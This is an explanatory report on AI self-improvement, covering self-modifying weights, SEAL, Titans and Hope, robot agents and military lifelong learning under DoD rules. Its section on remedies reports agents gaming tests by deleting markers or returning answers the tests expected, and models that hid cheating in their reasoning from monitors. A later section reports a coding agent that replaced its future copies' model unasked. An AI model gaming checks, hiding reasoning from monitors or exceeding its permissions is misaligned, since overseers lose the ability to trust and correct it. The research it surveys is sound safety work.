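A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The overlap is the area shared by the agent's box and a reference box, divided by the total area the two cover. The model draws the reference box after being told the correct answer. The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects how far the reference box can be trusted. To set it, the system blurs the whole picture, then only the reference region, and measures how much the model's confidence in the correct answer drops each time. The weight is high if the answer depends strongly on the picture and mostly on that region. With a weight of 0.8, a correct answer with an overlap of 0.53 scores 0.71, while a correct answer with no overlap scores 0.5. GEPA's original score would be the same for both.

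Across four models and five kinds of picture, VISIONSI raised GEPA's average accuracy from 58.7 to 67 per cent and the average overlap from 36.4 to 47.2 per cent. It also raised the accuracy of Hyperagents, whose improver can edit itself, from 56 to 68.3 per cent. Part of the gain in accuracy came from a separate feature that groups similar questions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-placed box does not prove that the model used that part of the picture. They mostly compared finished agents with the originals, so they could not show how often a kept revision causes drift or how far the drift would go over many more rounds.

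A model trained on its own output can drift even without a faulty score. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's texts concerns a particular subject, and its successor learns only from a sample of 1,000 of those texts. The sample has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none on that subject, and the successor then cannot learn about it. If each model reproduces the proportions in its training data and every generation learns only from the last, the subject has about an 84 per cent chance of disappearing within ten generations. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of loss in language models in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models could avoid it if the original data stayed in the training set alongside the generated texts.

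### What the remedies cost

A held-out test, on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes, can reveal both lucky scores and changes that suit only the original test. The agent that the DGM evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20 per cent for the starting agent, so some of its improvement was general. Running one such test at the end of a run takes little time. But if the builders use the result to choose between versions, those tasks are no longer held out, and the next test needs new ones. Checking every round this way would require a steady supply of new tasks.

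Builders can also put the evaluator where the system cannot edit it. Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. This takes little extra computing time, and it would have kept the system from deleting the markers if the code that wrote them had been protected. It would not have stopped most of the cheating in Vaid's experiments, where an agent could leave the test file alone and write code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this. Fixed parts may also slow later progress. Zhang and colleagues think the DGM's fixed rules for choosing parents might limit how much it can speed up its own improvement.

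Formal checks could rule out code that merely returns expected answers, but writing a specification and finding a proof can take a long time. It is also rarely possible to prove that a change is useful, as with the Gödel machine. Zhang and colleagues note that a new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one set-up and confuse it in another.

Human review caught the DGM's cheating, but it is slow. If a reviewer needed an hour for each change, reviewing the 80 changes in a DGM run would take two working weeks, about as long as the run itself. ELITE, a later method that skips benchmark tests, finished in about five hours. Reviewing only the five changes it accepted in one run would take another five hours.

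AI reviewers are faster, and the one in Vaid's experiments approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help. Adding a monitor's verdict to the training reward is riskier. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models under strong pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it, much as in Google's accidental experiment. Keeping the verdict out of the reward keeps the monitor useful, but someone has to decide what to do about each case it finds.

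The timing of a warning also matters. When an honest agent warned its team about a cheat that the record had not yet labelled, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat was already marked as accepted. A system that builds on each change as soon as it passes an automatic test leaves no time for such a warning, so it would have to hold changes back until the slower checks had finished.

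## Can an AI model rewrite its own weights?

An AI model can change its own weights, and researchers have found several ways to make this useful. Some networks adjust some of their weights as they read, and others write their own training material. In November 2026 a language model edited its weights directly and solved more mathematics problems afterwards. In most of these systems people fixed the rule for making changes, and some of the changes disappear when the text ends. There is no public evidence that any widely used model updates its own weights during use. One obstacle is that new training tends to damage old skills.

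### Training, then freezing

In ordinary training, a separate program changes the weights. It gives the network an example, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss and goes on to the next example. People choose the examples, the loss and the size of the steps.

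A model frozen after training can still use new information in its prompt, but the information is gone in the next conversation unless software outside the model has saved it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model after its release, but a network that learns a second task often loses the ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

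A network with only two weights can show why. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right output is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right output is 0.

| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (should be 2) | Output on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After further training on B alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
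| After alternating between A and B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Training on B lowers w₁, which task A also uses. Weights of 0 and 2 would work for both tasks, but nothing in B's examples pushes w₂ towards 2. Alternating between the tasks finds that solution, so a common remedy is to keep some old examples and mix them with the new ones. Another remedy is to penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. In this network, however, holding w₁ at 1 would protect task A but make task B impossible to learn.

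LLMs have the same problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which further training eroded models' specialist knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Larger models lost more, at least between one and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights). Part of such a loss may be recoverable, because a model can retain knowledge it no longer applies properly.

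A model also forgets less when it learns from rewards for its own answers than when it imitates answers from elsewhere. Hou and colleagues attribute this to how much the training changes the model's behaviour. Many sets of weights can solve a new task, and reward training tends to find one that keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was. Reward training reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. The problem was serious enough for DARPA to set up a programme, Lifelong Learning Machines.

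### Networks that write to themselves

In 1993, Schmidhuber proposed a network that would control its own weight changes. It had special outputs for selecting any one of its weights by number and changing it, and inputs for reading that weight's value. A network with a million weights would need a 20-digit binary number to select one.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, revived the idea with Schmidhuber, using a method that changes many weights at once. The weights form a table of numbers, or matrix, called W. At each step t the network calculates:

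y_t, k_t, q_t, β_t = W_{t−1} φ(x_t)

v̄_t = W_{t−1} φ(k_t)

v_t = W_{t−1} φ(q_t)

W_t = W_{t−1} + σ(β_t) (v_t − v̄_t) ⊗ φ(k_t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_t | The input at step t |
| W_{t−1}, W_t | The weights before and after the step |
| y_t | The network's output |
| k_t | The key, which determines where in the matrix to write |
| q_t | The query, which determines where to find the new content |
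| v̄_t, v_t | The content now stored under the key, and the content to replace it with |
| β_t | The strength of the change, which σ converts to a number between 0 and 1 |
| φ | A function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 |
| ⊗ | The outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other to make a matrix |

Suppose the key selects only the second column of W and the query selects only the fifth. If the top number is 4 in the second column and 10 in the fifth, and σ(β) is 0.5, the 4 becomes 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7. The network has moved its second column of weights halfway toward its fifth. Normally the key and query each select several columns to different degrees.

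W produces the key, the query and the strength of the change, so each change can affect how the network makes the next one. The four formulas never change, and ordinary training sets only the starting weights, W₀. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which used the same kind of network to learn methods of continual learning, calls these starting weights the "seed" of the self-modification procedure.

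Irie and colleagues compared their network with DeltaNet, in which one network with fixed weights rewrites the weights of another. The two did about equally well at learning to recognise new images from a few examples. When the images suddenly switched from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-modifying network classified 53.3 per cent of the photographs correctly and DeltaNet 50.4 per cent.

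They also trained networks on six video games together and tested them on new levels. The self-modifying network scored 20.0, DeltaNet 18.6, and a version without self-modification 15.3. The lead over DeltaNet is within the variation between runs, but the network's changes to its own weights do seem to have been useful. When the researchers erased them every 50 steps, instead of keeping them until the end of an episode, the score dropped to 16.1.

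These networks had about a million trainable parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical LLM. Irie and colleagues also warned that nothing guarantees a network will keep to its original objective as it modifies itself over a long period.

### Titans and Hope

In test-time training, a model temporarily adjusts some of its weights to fit the material it is working on. A language model can do this without labeled data, because it can check each prediction against the next word in the text.

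A Google design called Titans uses a related method to deal with very long texts. Most LLMs are Transformers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones in view, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, limited these comparisons to a short stretch of text and added a memory for the rest. The memory, M, is a small neural network that keeps learning while the model is in use. The model turns each token into a key k and a value v, and trains M to produce the value when given the key. The loss ℓ is the squared difference between M(k) and v. The memory changes by these rules:

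S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, which is large when a token is surprising. S is the accumulated surprise, θ sets the effect of new surprise, η sets how much old surprise carries over, and α sets how much of the memory is erased.

For example, suppose the memory is a single weight of 4, the key is 1 and the value is 10. The gradient is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. With θ = 0.1, α = 0 and no earlier surprise, the weight rises by 1.2 to 5.2. If η is 0.5 and the next token causes no surprise, the weight still rises by 0.6, to 5.8. This carry-over helps the memory store both a surprising event and what follows it.

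While Titans is in use, the weights that produce the keys and values stay fixed, as does a separate store of knowledge about the task. The researchers reported that Titans could handle texts of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results difficult to reproduce because the original paper had no accompanying code and left several design choices unclear.

The Google researchers' later model, Hope, can change more of itself. Small networks produce its keys and values and set how fast it learns and forgets. These networks also learn during use, and each generates its own training targets. Only the part that makes queries, which look things up in the memory, has fixed weights. Hope also has a chain of larger blocks that update at different intervals, so a slow block may still hold something a faster one has lost.

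With 760 million parameters, Hope averaged 52.3 per cent on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 51.7 per cent for Titans and 50.1 per cent for a Transformer. Hope scored 100 per cent at finding a single passkey in a text of 16,000 tokens, against 79.8 per cent for the Transformer. But in a harder test with several keys, it scored only 14.8 per cent, against the Transformer's 61.4 per cent. Hope has to compress what it reads, whereas a Transformer can look back at the original text.

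In another experiment, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their input. An ordinary model did much worse when it learned the languages one after the other than when it learned each separately. A model with three extra levels of Hope's memory avoided most of that decline.

"Self-modifying" is a fair name for Hope, since its weights change during use and affect how they change later. But the update formula, the loss and the update intervals stay fixed, and the starting weights come from ordinary training. The loss measures how well the memory recalls what it has stored, so a change that lowers it need not make the model better at anything else. Behrouz and colleagues say that what a model learns through test-time training does not persist once the text is removed. For Titans, the changing weights are closer to notes on the current text than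 to a lasting improvement. Hope's slower blocks are meant to keep knowledge for longer, but benchmarks cannot show how well they would keep it over months of use.

Giving a network more control over its own updates can also make it unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapted the self-modifying part of Hope to images, had to limit the size of those updates.

### SEAL

A model can also make lasting changes by writing its own training material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, developed a method called SEAL at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with some of the money coming from the US Army and Air Force. They used it to teach a model facts from short passages:

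1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit.
2. An ordinary training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on this material, which means training it a little further.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the reward.
4. The model writes five self-edits for each passage. The researchers keep the best one and train the model to write more like it.

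The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters. The researchers put it through two rounds of 50 passages each, then tested it on new passages. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly after learning one passage at a time or 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
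| With implications from the original model | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With implications from the SEAL-trained model | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Writing out implications helped even before the model had practised. Practice added another 7.3 points with single passages, making the small model as good as the much larger GPT-4.1 at writing training material. It added only 2.8 points with 200 passages.

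In a second experiment, a one-billion-parameter model chose how to transform the examples in a visual puzzle and which training settings to use. After practice, 72.5 per cent of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best human-designed settings, which succeeded every time.

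SEAL takes a lot of computation because it has to train and test a copy of the model to judge each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages needed 750 of these trials and took about six hours on two H100s, which are powerful AI chips. The method also did nothing to prevent forgetting, and when the model learned passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined, though they did not collapse.

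SEAL meets the basic test for recursive self-improvement, because the training it keeps makes the model better at writing later self-edits. But the gains diminished after two rounds, and people supplied the questions used to measure them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold. In SEAL and in that paper's experiments, the model could choose only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure then updated the weights.

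### A model that edits its weights directly

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues did not use the training procedure. They gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems, and let it run itself. According to Faisal's *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026), the model looked for a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished its finished answers from those that had run out of tokens, then changed its weights to weaken that pattern.

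After the edit, the model answered about 32 more of 490 unseen problems correctly, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. The researchers had chosen this test in advance, and a second, independent editing session produced a significant improvement too. They also tried the method on a deliberately damaged copy of the model. Downes (2026) reports in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that larger models were better at this kind of repair.

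This is the clearest case so far of a model rewriting its own weights, because the model both diagnosed the fault and devised the change. But the edit seems to have removed an obstacle to using abilities the model already had. Weakening a tendency to run on too long is much simpler than adding a new skill, which would probably involve many weights.

### Why released models stay frozen

An agent can also retrain its own model with ordinary tools if it has access to the weights. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance replaced the model behind its future copies with a retrained version, although nobody had asked it to.

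Developers have good reasons not to let the models in their products rewrite their own weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, more than the computing time. Safety reviews, benchmark results and customers' own tests all apply to one particular set of weights, and may no longer apply if the weights change every day.

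The paper's solution is for the model to learn without altering its released file. The file stores each weight in four binary digits, which allows only 16 levels, so a weight can move slightly without changing its level. The paper includes a proof that training cannot push the weights outside the permitted range. However, even with the file unchanged, a model that has learned something new can give different answers, which the earlier tests didn't cover.

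*CLaaS* (2026) updates the weights more directly, using feedback from a model's work after release. It trains the model on past experiences along with new ones, much like alternating between tasks A and B.

Other researchers leave the weights alone and save what an agent learns as text. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this with two commercial models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Mistral Large failed one task in all four attempts without a store of earlier feedback, but completed it in three of four attempts with one. Neither model could complete some of the other tasks under any condition. Stored text is easy to change and easy for people to check, but the agent has to find the right entry each time. Hou and colleagues add that a summary can leave out the reason for an earlier decision, so the agent may later undo an improvement.

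Developers can also collect feedback from users and train a later version on it. Niu and colleagues distinguish this from learning during use, because only the later version benefits. Widely used models therefore improve mainly when their developers release new versions. Notes and software outside the weights carry information from one conversation to the next.

### Robots that improve through practice

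Robots would benefit from learning while they work, because no training set covers every object and room they will encounter. Researchers have built robots that update their control weights through practice, but the general-purpose models that can now operate robots still work with fixed weights. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 stayed fixed when the models issued low-level commands directly to robots in 2026.

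Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, tested how much a robot could improve if only its instructions changed. A frozen LLM controlled a simulated arm. After each round of practice, an LLM rewrote the rules and facts that the controller read. Every number in the facts had to come from the robot's measurements. The system kept a new version only if it succeeded in at least three more validation trials than the old one and was no less safe.

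In five runs, the improved instructions produced 18 to 42 more successes in 99 trials on new kinds of task. These large gains came mainly from efficiency. The controller could call the LLM only 14 times per task, and it learned to get more robot actions out of each call. The advantage didn't carry over to the one other LLM tested.

Yang and Xu also let the system rewrite its own method of improvement. At first it filled the method with instructions for this particular robot arm, so they added a rule that the method had to suit any robot. One rewrite then passed the tests, and the instructions it produced scored higher than those from the original method. With only three runs of each, Yang and Xu could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

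The new method also failed a safety test that Yang and Xu had set in advance, because the arm touched the table in two trials, which never happened with the original method. Across all the trials on new tasks, the arm touched the table seven times, always with improved instructions. Part of the gripper extended 12 millimetres below the tip position that the robot's tools reported, so the agent could not learn this from its own measurements. Yang and Xu concluded that the software controlling the arm's movements should enforce the necessary clearance, where the agent cannot change it.

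## Can a military system go on learning after it is fielded?

A military system can go on learning after it enters service, but the public examples are experiments, and in most of them very little of the system could change. In 1998 and in the 2000s, research aircraft adjusted their own flight controls in the air. DARPA later funded machines meant to learn throughout their working lives. In simulation, earlier tasks often helped these machines learn new ones faster, but many lost some skill at the old tasks. The AI agents that now fly fighter jets seem to learn on the ground, between flights. US rules don't forbid learning in the field, but they require new tests after a change, which is hard to do for a weapon that changes constantly.

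### The case for and against

DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) argues that a system frozen after training cannot react to circumstances nobody foresaw, and that taking it offline to retrain it is slow. The delay could be serious in war, where a missile may damage a wing, or an enemy may jam a sensor or bring in a new decoy. A decoy that fools one copy of a frozen system will probably fool every other copy until engineers retrain them. Siegelmann, who managed the DARPA programme meant to solve this problem, described in her 2018 slides, *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, a fielded machine that keeps making the same mistakes after the situation has changed.

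As with commercial models, the main argument against learning in the field is that test results apply only to the version tested. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 missions, testers need about 3,000 missions in a row without a failure. If the system then changes, they may have to start again. A hundred aircraft that each learn from their own flights would become a hundred different systems. An enemy who knows a weapon is learning can also try to teach it something false, for instance by staging harmless encounters that resemble an attack.

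The Air Force Research Laboratory funded work on a similar problem in self-repairing software. Gamble (2019), in *Embedding Verification Awareness in Self-Repairing Systems*, describes a framework that identifies which of the system's critical properties a repair would affect, and estimates the risk that it would violate them, before the system makes the repair. Gamble also tried automatic repair tools on a small program in which a traveller collects targets and checks for enemies. One of the resulting repairs removed the check for enemies, and another simply marked a target as collected. Both could pass a test that measured only the number of targets collected.

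### Aircraft that adjust their own controls

Flight control is a good place to try learning in the air because the error can be measured almost at once. The error is the difference between the movement the pilot asks for and the movement the sensors measure.

In December 1998 Boeing tested control software called RESTORE (Reconfigurable Control for Tailless Fighter Aircraft) for the Air Force Research Laboratory. It used the X-36, a remotely piloted model of a tailless fighter at 28 per cent of full size. The controller contained a model of how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces, the movable parts that steer it. It worked backwards from the movement it wanted to the command that should produce it, and a neural network learned a correction during the flight. In simplified form:

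command = (wanted acceleration + correction) / expected acceleration per degree

Suppose the model predicts that each degree of deflection will produce a rolling acceleration of 10 units, and the pilot wants 20. With no correction, the controller commands 2 degrees. If damage has halved the effect of the control surface, those 2 degrees produce only 10 units. The network responds to the shortfall, without having to identify the damage, by raising the correction until it reaches 20. The command is then (20 + 20) / 10 = 4 degrees, which produces the 20 units the pilot wanted.

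RESTORE was meant to compensate for damaged or faulty control surfaces. NASA considered the approach viable after two flights on the X-36, a small uncrewed aircraft it had developed with Boeing. Those flights could not show how the software would handle all the ways a full-size fighter can be damaged.

NASA later tested neural networks in a modified F-15 with a pilot aboard. In one set of flights, engineers simulated a jam in one of the two moving halves of the horizontal tail, and pilots flew in formation with the network on and off. In 2007 John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported that, with the network on, the aircraft generally responded better when the pilot raised or lowered the nose. They also found that it tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot and the aircraft keep overcorrecting for each other. Pilots may find it harder to learn how a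 damaged aircraft handles if the controller is changing at the same time.

In both projects, only the correction could adapt. The engineers fixed the goal, the rest of the controller and the network's learning rule. The F-15's pilot could also switch off the experimental system and return to the ordinary controls. These limits made the flights acceptable, but they also meant that the aircraft could recover a lost ability but not acquire a new one, such as a better way to evade a missile.

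### Lifelong Learning Machines

DARPA announced a more ambitious programme, Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), in 2017. It wanted systems that would become "increasingly expert while performing tasks", in the words of DARPA's *L2M*, without forgetting what they had learned before. Siegelmann's examples were a car that gets better on snow each time it drives on it, and a plane that learns to fly more efficiently and safely. Her slides list five abilities the systems needed:

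- learning during use
- applying old skills to new tasks without losing them
- choosing what to pay attention to according to the mission
- knowing when to learn and when to leave existing knowledge alone
- behaving correctly even while they continue to change

About 30 research groups took part. In an early result from the University of Southern California, a robotic limb with animal-like tendons learned a walking movement after five minutes of random play. It could also recover when something upset its balance.

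*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the five measures the programme's evaluators used to compare systems that did very different things. Retention is the change in a system's performance on a task between first learning it and returning to it later, so a negative number means forgetting. The other four are ratios, and a score above 1 is good. Forward transfer compares performance on a new task before and after the system has learned a different one. Backward transfer does the same for a task the system already knows. If a system scores 50 on task A, learns task B and then scores 40 on A, its backward transfer is 40/50, or 0.8. The last two measures compare the system's performance and learning speed with those of a specialist trained on only one task.

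The table gives average results for one version of each team's system.

| Team and simulated task | Retention | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Performance against a specialist | Learning speed against a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Needed to count as lifelong learning* | *Above 0* | *Above 1* | *Above 1* | *Above 1* | *Above 1* |
| University of Pennsylvania: household robot looking for objects | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
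| Teledyne: drone recognising vehicles and road signs | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| HRL Laboratories: driving a car and a motorcycle | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Argonne National Laboratory: exploring a landscape | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI: small battles and other tasks in the game StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

The systems were better at transfer than at retention. Over 18 versions and test conditions, forward transfer passed its threshold in 13 and retention in only three. The retention figure somewhat overstates the forgetting, because a system passed only if its score was clearly above zero in a statistical test. A system that remembered everything but did not improve would have failed. The Pennsylvania robot's average retention score was positive, but its results varied too much between runs to pass. Even so, average retention was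 below zero in 13 of the 18 cases. The large transfer ratios can also mislead, because a ratio can be huge when the first score was close to zero. Baker and colleagues had to add a different formula for such cases.

HRL's system protected old knowledge by resisting changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. When the team cut the strength of this protection to a tenth of its usual value, performance against the specialists rose by about 30 per cent, while learning speed fell by about half. Retention rose from −2.73 to 0.26, although weaker protection would be expected to lower it. HRL's explanation is that strong protection had been preserving skills the system had only half learned. SRI's results suggest that timing matters too. Its system stored what it had learned in a separate "sleep" phase. Retention improved from −5.68 to −0.53 when SRI added a statistical test for changes in the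 system's surroundings to decide when it should sleep, though the uncertainty in both figures was large.

The biggest gap for military use is that the evaluators could not measure how quickly a system recovered after a sudden change, which is what a commander would most want to know about a damaged or jammed machine. They tried a measure but dropped it because some systems never got back to their earlier performance and the scores were too noisy to judge the others. None of the five remaining measures covers the last ability on Siegelmann's list, correct behaviour in a system that keeps changing.

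The order of experience makes testing harder still. HRL used three tasks with two variants each. Those six variants can come in 720 orders if each comes only once, and the team ran 33 simulated lifetimes in one of its two main tests. A weapon in the field would meet far more kinds of situation, in an order the enemy partly chooses.

DARPA now lists L2M as complete. All five systems in the final evaluation worked in simulation, and DARPA's page names no fielded equipment from the programme. L2M's most useful product may be its tests, which showed that a system can get much better at learning new tasks while slowly getting worse at old ones.

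### AI agents that fly fighter jets

An agent that flies a fighter in combat must learn far more than how to correct the controls, and there is no public sign that any agent has learned this in the air. In December 2022, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme began letting AI agents trained by trial and error in simulators fly the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. In September 2023 they flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported in 2024 that its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. People made and checked these changes on the ground between flights.

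DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of several that the Air Force and DARPA have converted under the VENOM programme. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors, and a pilot in the cockpit can turn the agent on or off with a switch. James Valpiani, the DARPA manager in charge, said the team had done this "without changing the jet's core software".

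That statement concerns the aircraft's own software, which stays the same however often engineers replace the agent running on top of it. Valpiani described the arrangement as an efficient way to develop AI for air combat, and DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, aims to speed up model development. This fits a cycle in which teams train an agent in simulation, fly it, study the results and train it again. DARPA doesn't state outright that the agents don't change during flight, but it mentions no learning in the air.

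Retraining on the ground weakens the case for learning in the field. If a team can train, check and load a new agent overnight, a frozen agent is out of date for a day at most. But retraining doesn't help an aircraft that loses part of a wing and has seconds to adjust. The narrow kind of adaptation on the F-15 suits that case better, and an aircraft could in principle use both.

### MATHBAC and DICE

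Two DARPA plans from April 2026 go further, though neither involves a weapon. DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026) calls for research on groups of AI agents that make scientific discoveries together. Its background section mentions existing systems "capable of rewriting their own code based on performance". DARPA objects that people still design such systems by trial and error, and it wants a mathematical theory of how agents should communicate.

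In the first phase, which lasts 16 months, the agents do not change. One set of teams works out which agents should communicate with each other, and when. Another tries to extract general laws from data. To test this, its agents must rediscover a known scientific principle after training only on literature that predates its discovery, and then find a new one. DARPA offers up to $2 million for each first-phase award.

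The 18-month second phase is supposed to introduce agent "self-evolution", in which the agents would help decide what to change about themselves and when. DARPA uses the term to cover fine-tuning an agent's weights, updating knowledge that the agents share, changing how they communicate, splitting one agent into several specialists, and creating new agents. The changes could happen between research projects or during them. DARPA expects gradual change to work better once the teams know how to improve communication between fixed agents.

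All of this is a plan. DARPA estimated that work would start in mid-September 2026, so the agents would not begin to evolve until early 2028 even if the schedule holds. The call gives only provisional goals for the second phase, and funding for that phase depends on the results of the first.

DARPA restricted MATHBAC to science partly because science offers a clear way to check an answer. If an agent proposes a new chemical reaction, chemists can test it in a laboratory. In combat it is often much harder to tell whether a decision was good, even afterwards, and the enemy may hide the result. Success in MATHBAC would therefore not show that self-changing agents could safely learn from battle, though the call lists military strategy among the fields that might eventually benefit.

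DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) is at an even earlier stage. It announces a future programme, and DARPA stressed that it was not yet inviting proposals. AI agents would form their own teams, with no central controller whose loss would stop the mission. The group is meant to keep working if the enemy destroys or takes over some agents, or if an agent develops aims of its own. A control on each agent would influence its reasoning while it runs, to keep it in its role and in line with the commander's intentions.

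DICE mainly involves changes to how the group is organised. The notice doesn't call for agents that retrain themselves or rewrite their code, so each could have a model that stays fixed. But a group can behave in ways that nobody saw when testing its members individually. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. DARPA plans to test DICE only in simulation and excludes real-world deployment from the programme.

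### What has to be retested

The latest published US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. If a weapon is changed after its first round of operational tests, the directive requires appropriate checks and tests to make sure that critical safety features still work and to identify any new "operating states".

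Suppose a weapon has four operating states: searching, tracking, attacking and returning to base. If an update adds a fifth state, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can require tests of the weapon's behaviour in that state. If an update instead lets the weapon go straight from searching to attacking, the whole system may need new operational tests.

The directive has no separate rule for a weapon that changes itself. Read literally, its testing requirement applies to every change, including those the weapon makes itself. The directive also defines an operating state broadly, as a variable or list of variables that reflects the system's status, so the weights of a neural network could arguably count. A weapon that updated its weights every minute would then need new tests every minute. On a more practical reading, officials could test the learning procedure in advance, together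 with strict limits on what it may alter, as engineers did with the F-15. The words "appropriate" and "as directed" seem to allow this, but a broad procedure would be much harder to test than a single correction.

A large change also needs approval from senior officials. Most types of autonomous weapon need this approval before formal development and again before they enter service. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases, but the separate testing requirements still apply.

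The directive offers another way to deal with new enemy tactics, which is for people to reprogram a weapon's AI quickly with new data. Testers must confirm that this is possible and show, before the weapon enters service, that it is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The rules thus favour quick changes by people over changes by the machine. They do not cover cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles, so an unarmed reconnaissance drone could learn in flight without falling under them.

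Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly officials apply all this. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy similarly commits its members to test AI systems for safety and robustness over their entire life cycle, but it doesn't specify which changes require a new test. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires many countries to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised them to check modified weapons too. The US directive likewise requires a legal review of modifications. Lawyers can review an occasional upgrade, but not each change a weapon makes to itself during a mission, so they would have to review the limits of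 its learning beforehand.

The American rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In the same order, he told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published revision.

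CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the new version of the directive to treat the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. An update to that software could then require new tests even if the drones and missiles it directs stayed the same. A defence bill in Congress would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with lawmakers.

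## Can AI design better AI architectures and chips?

AI systems have designed neural networks, training methods and parts of chips that match or slightly beat the work of human experts. They have nearly always improved systems other than themselves. The main exception is Google's AlphaEvolve, which has shortened the training of the Gemini models it runs on. The only published figure is a reduction of about 1 per cent.

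### A network that proposes networks

In neural architecture search, a program looks for a good network layout. Zoph and Le started the modern work on this at Google with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They used a small neural network, the controller, to design others that sort tiny pictures into ten classes.

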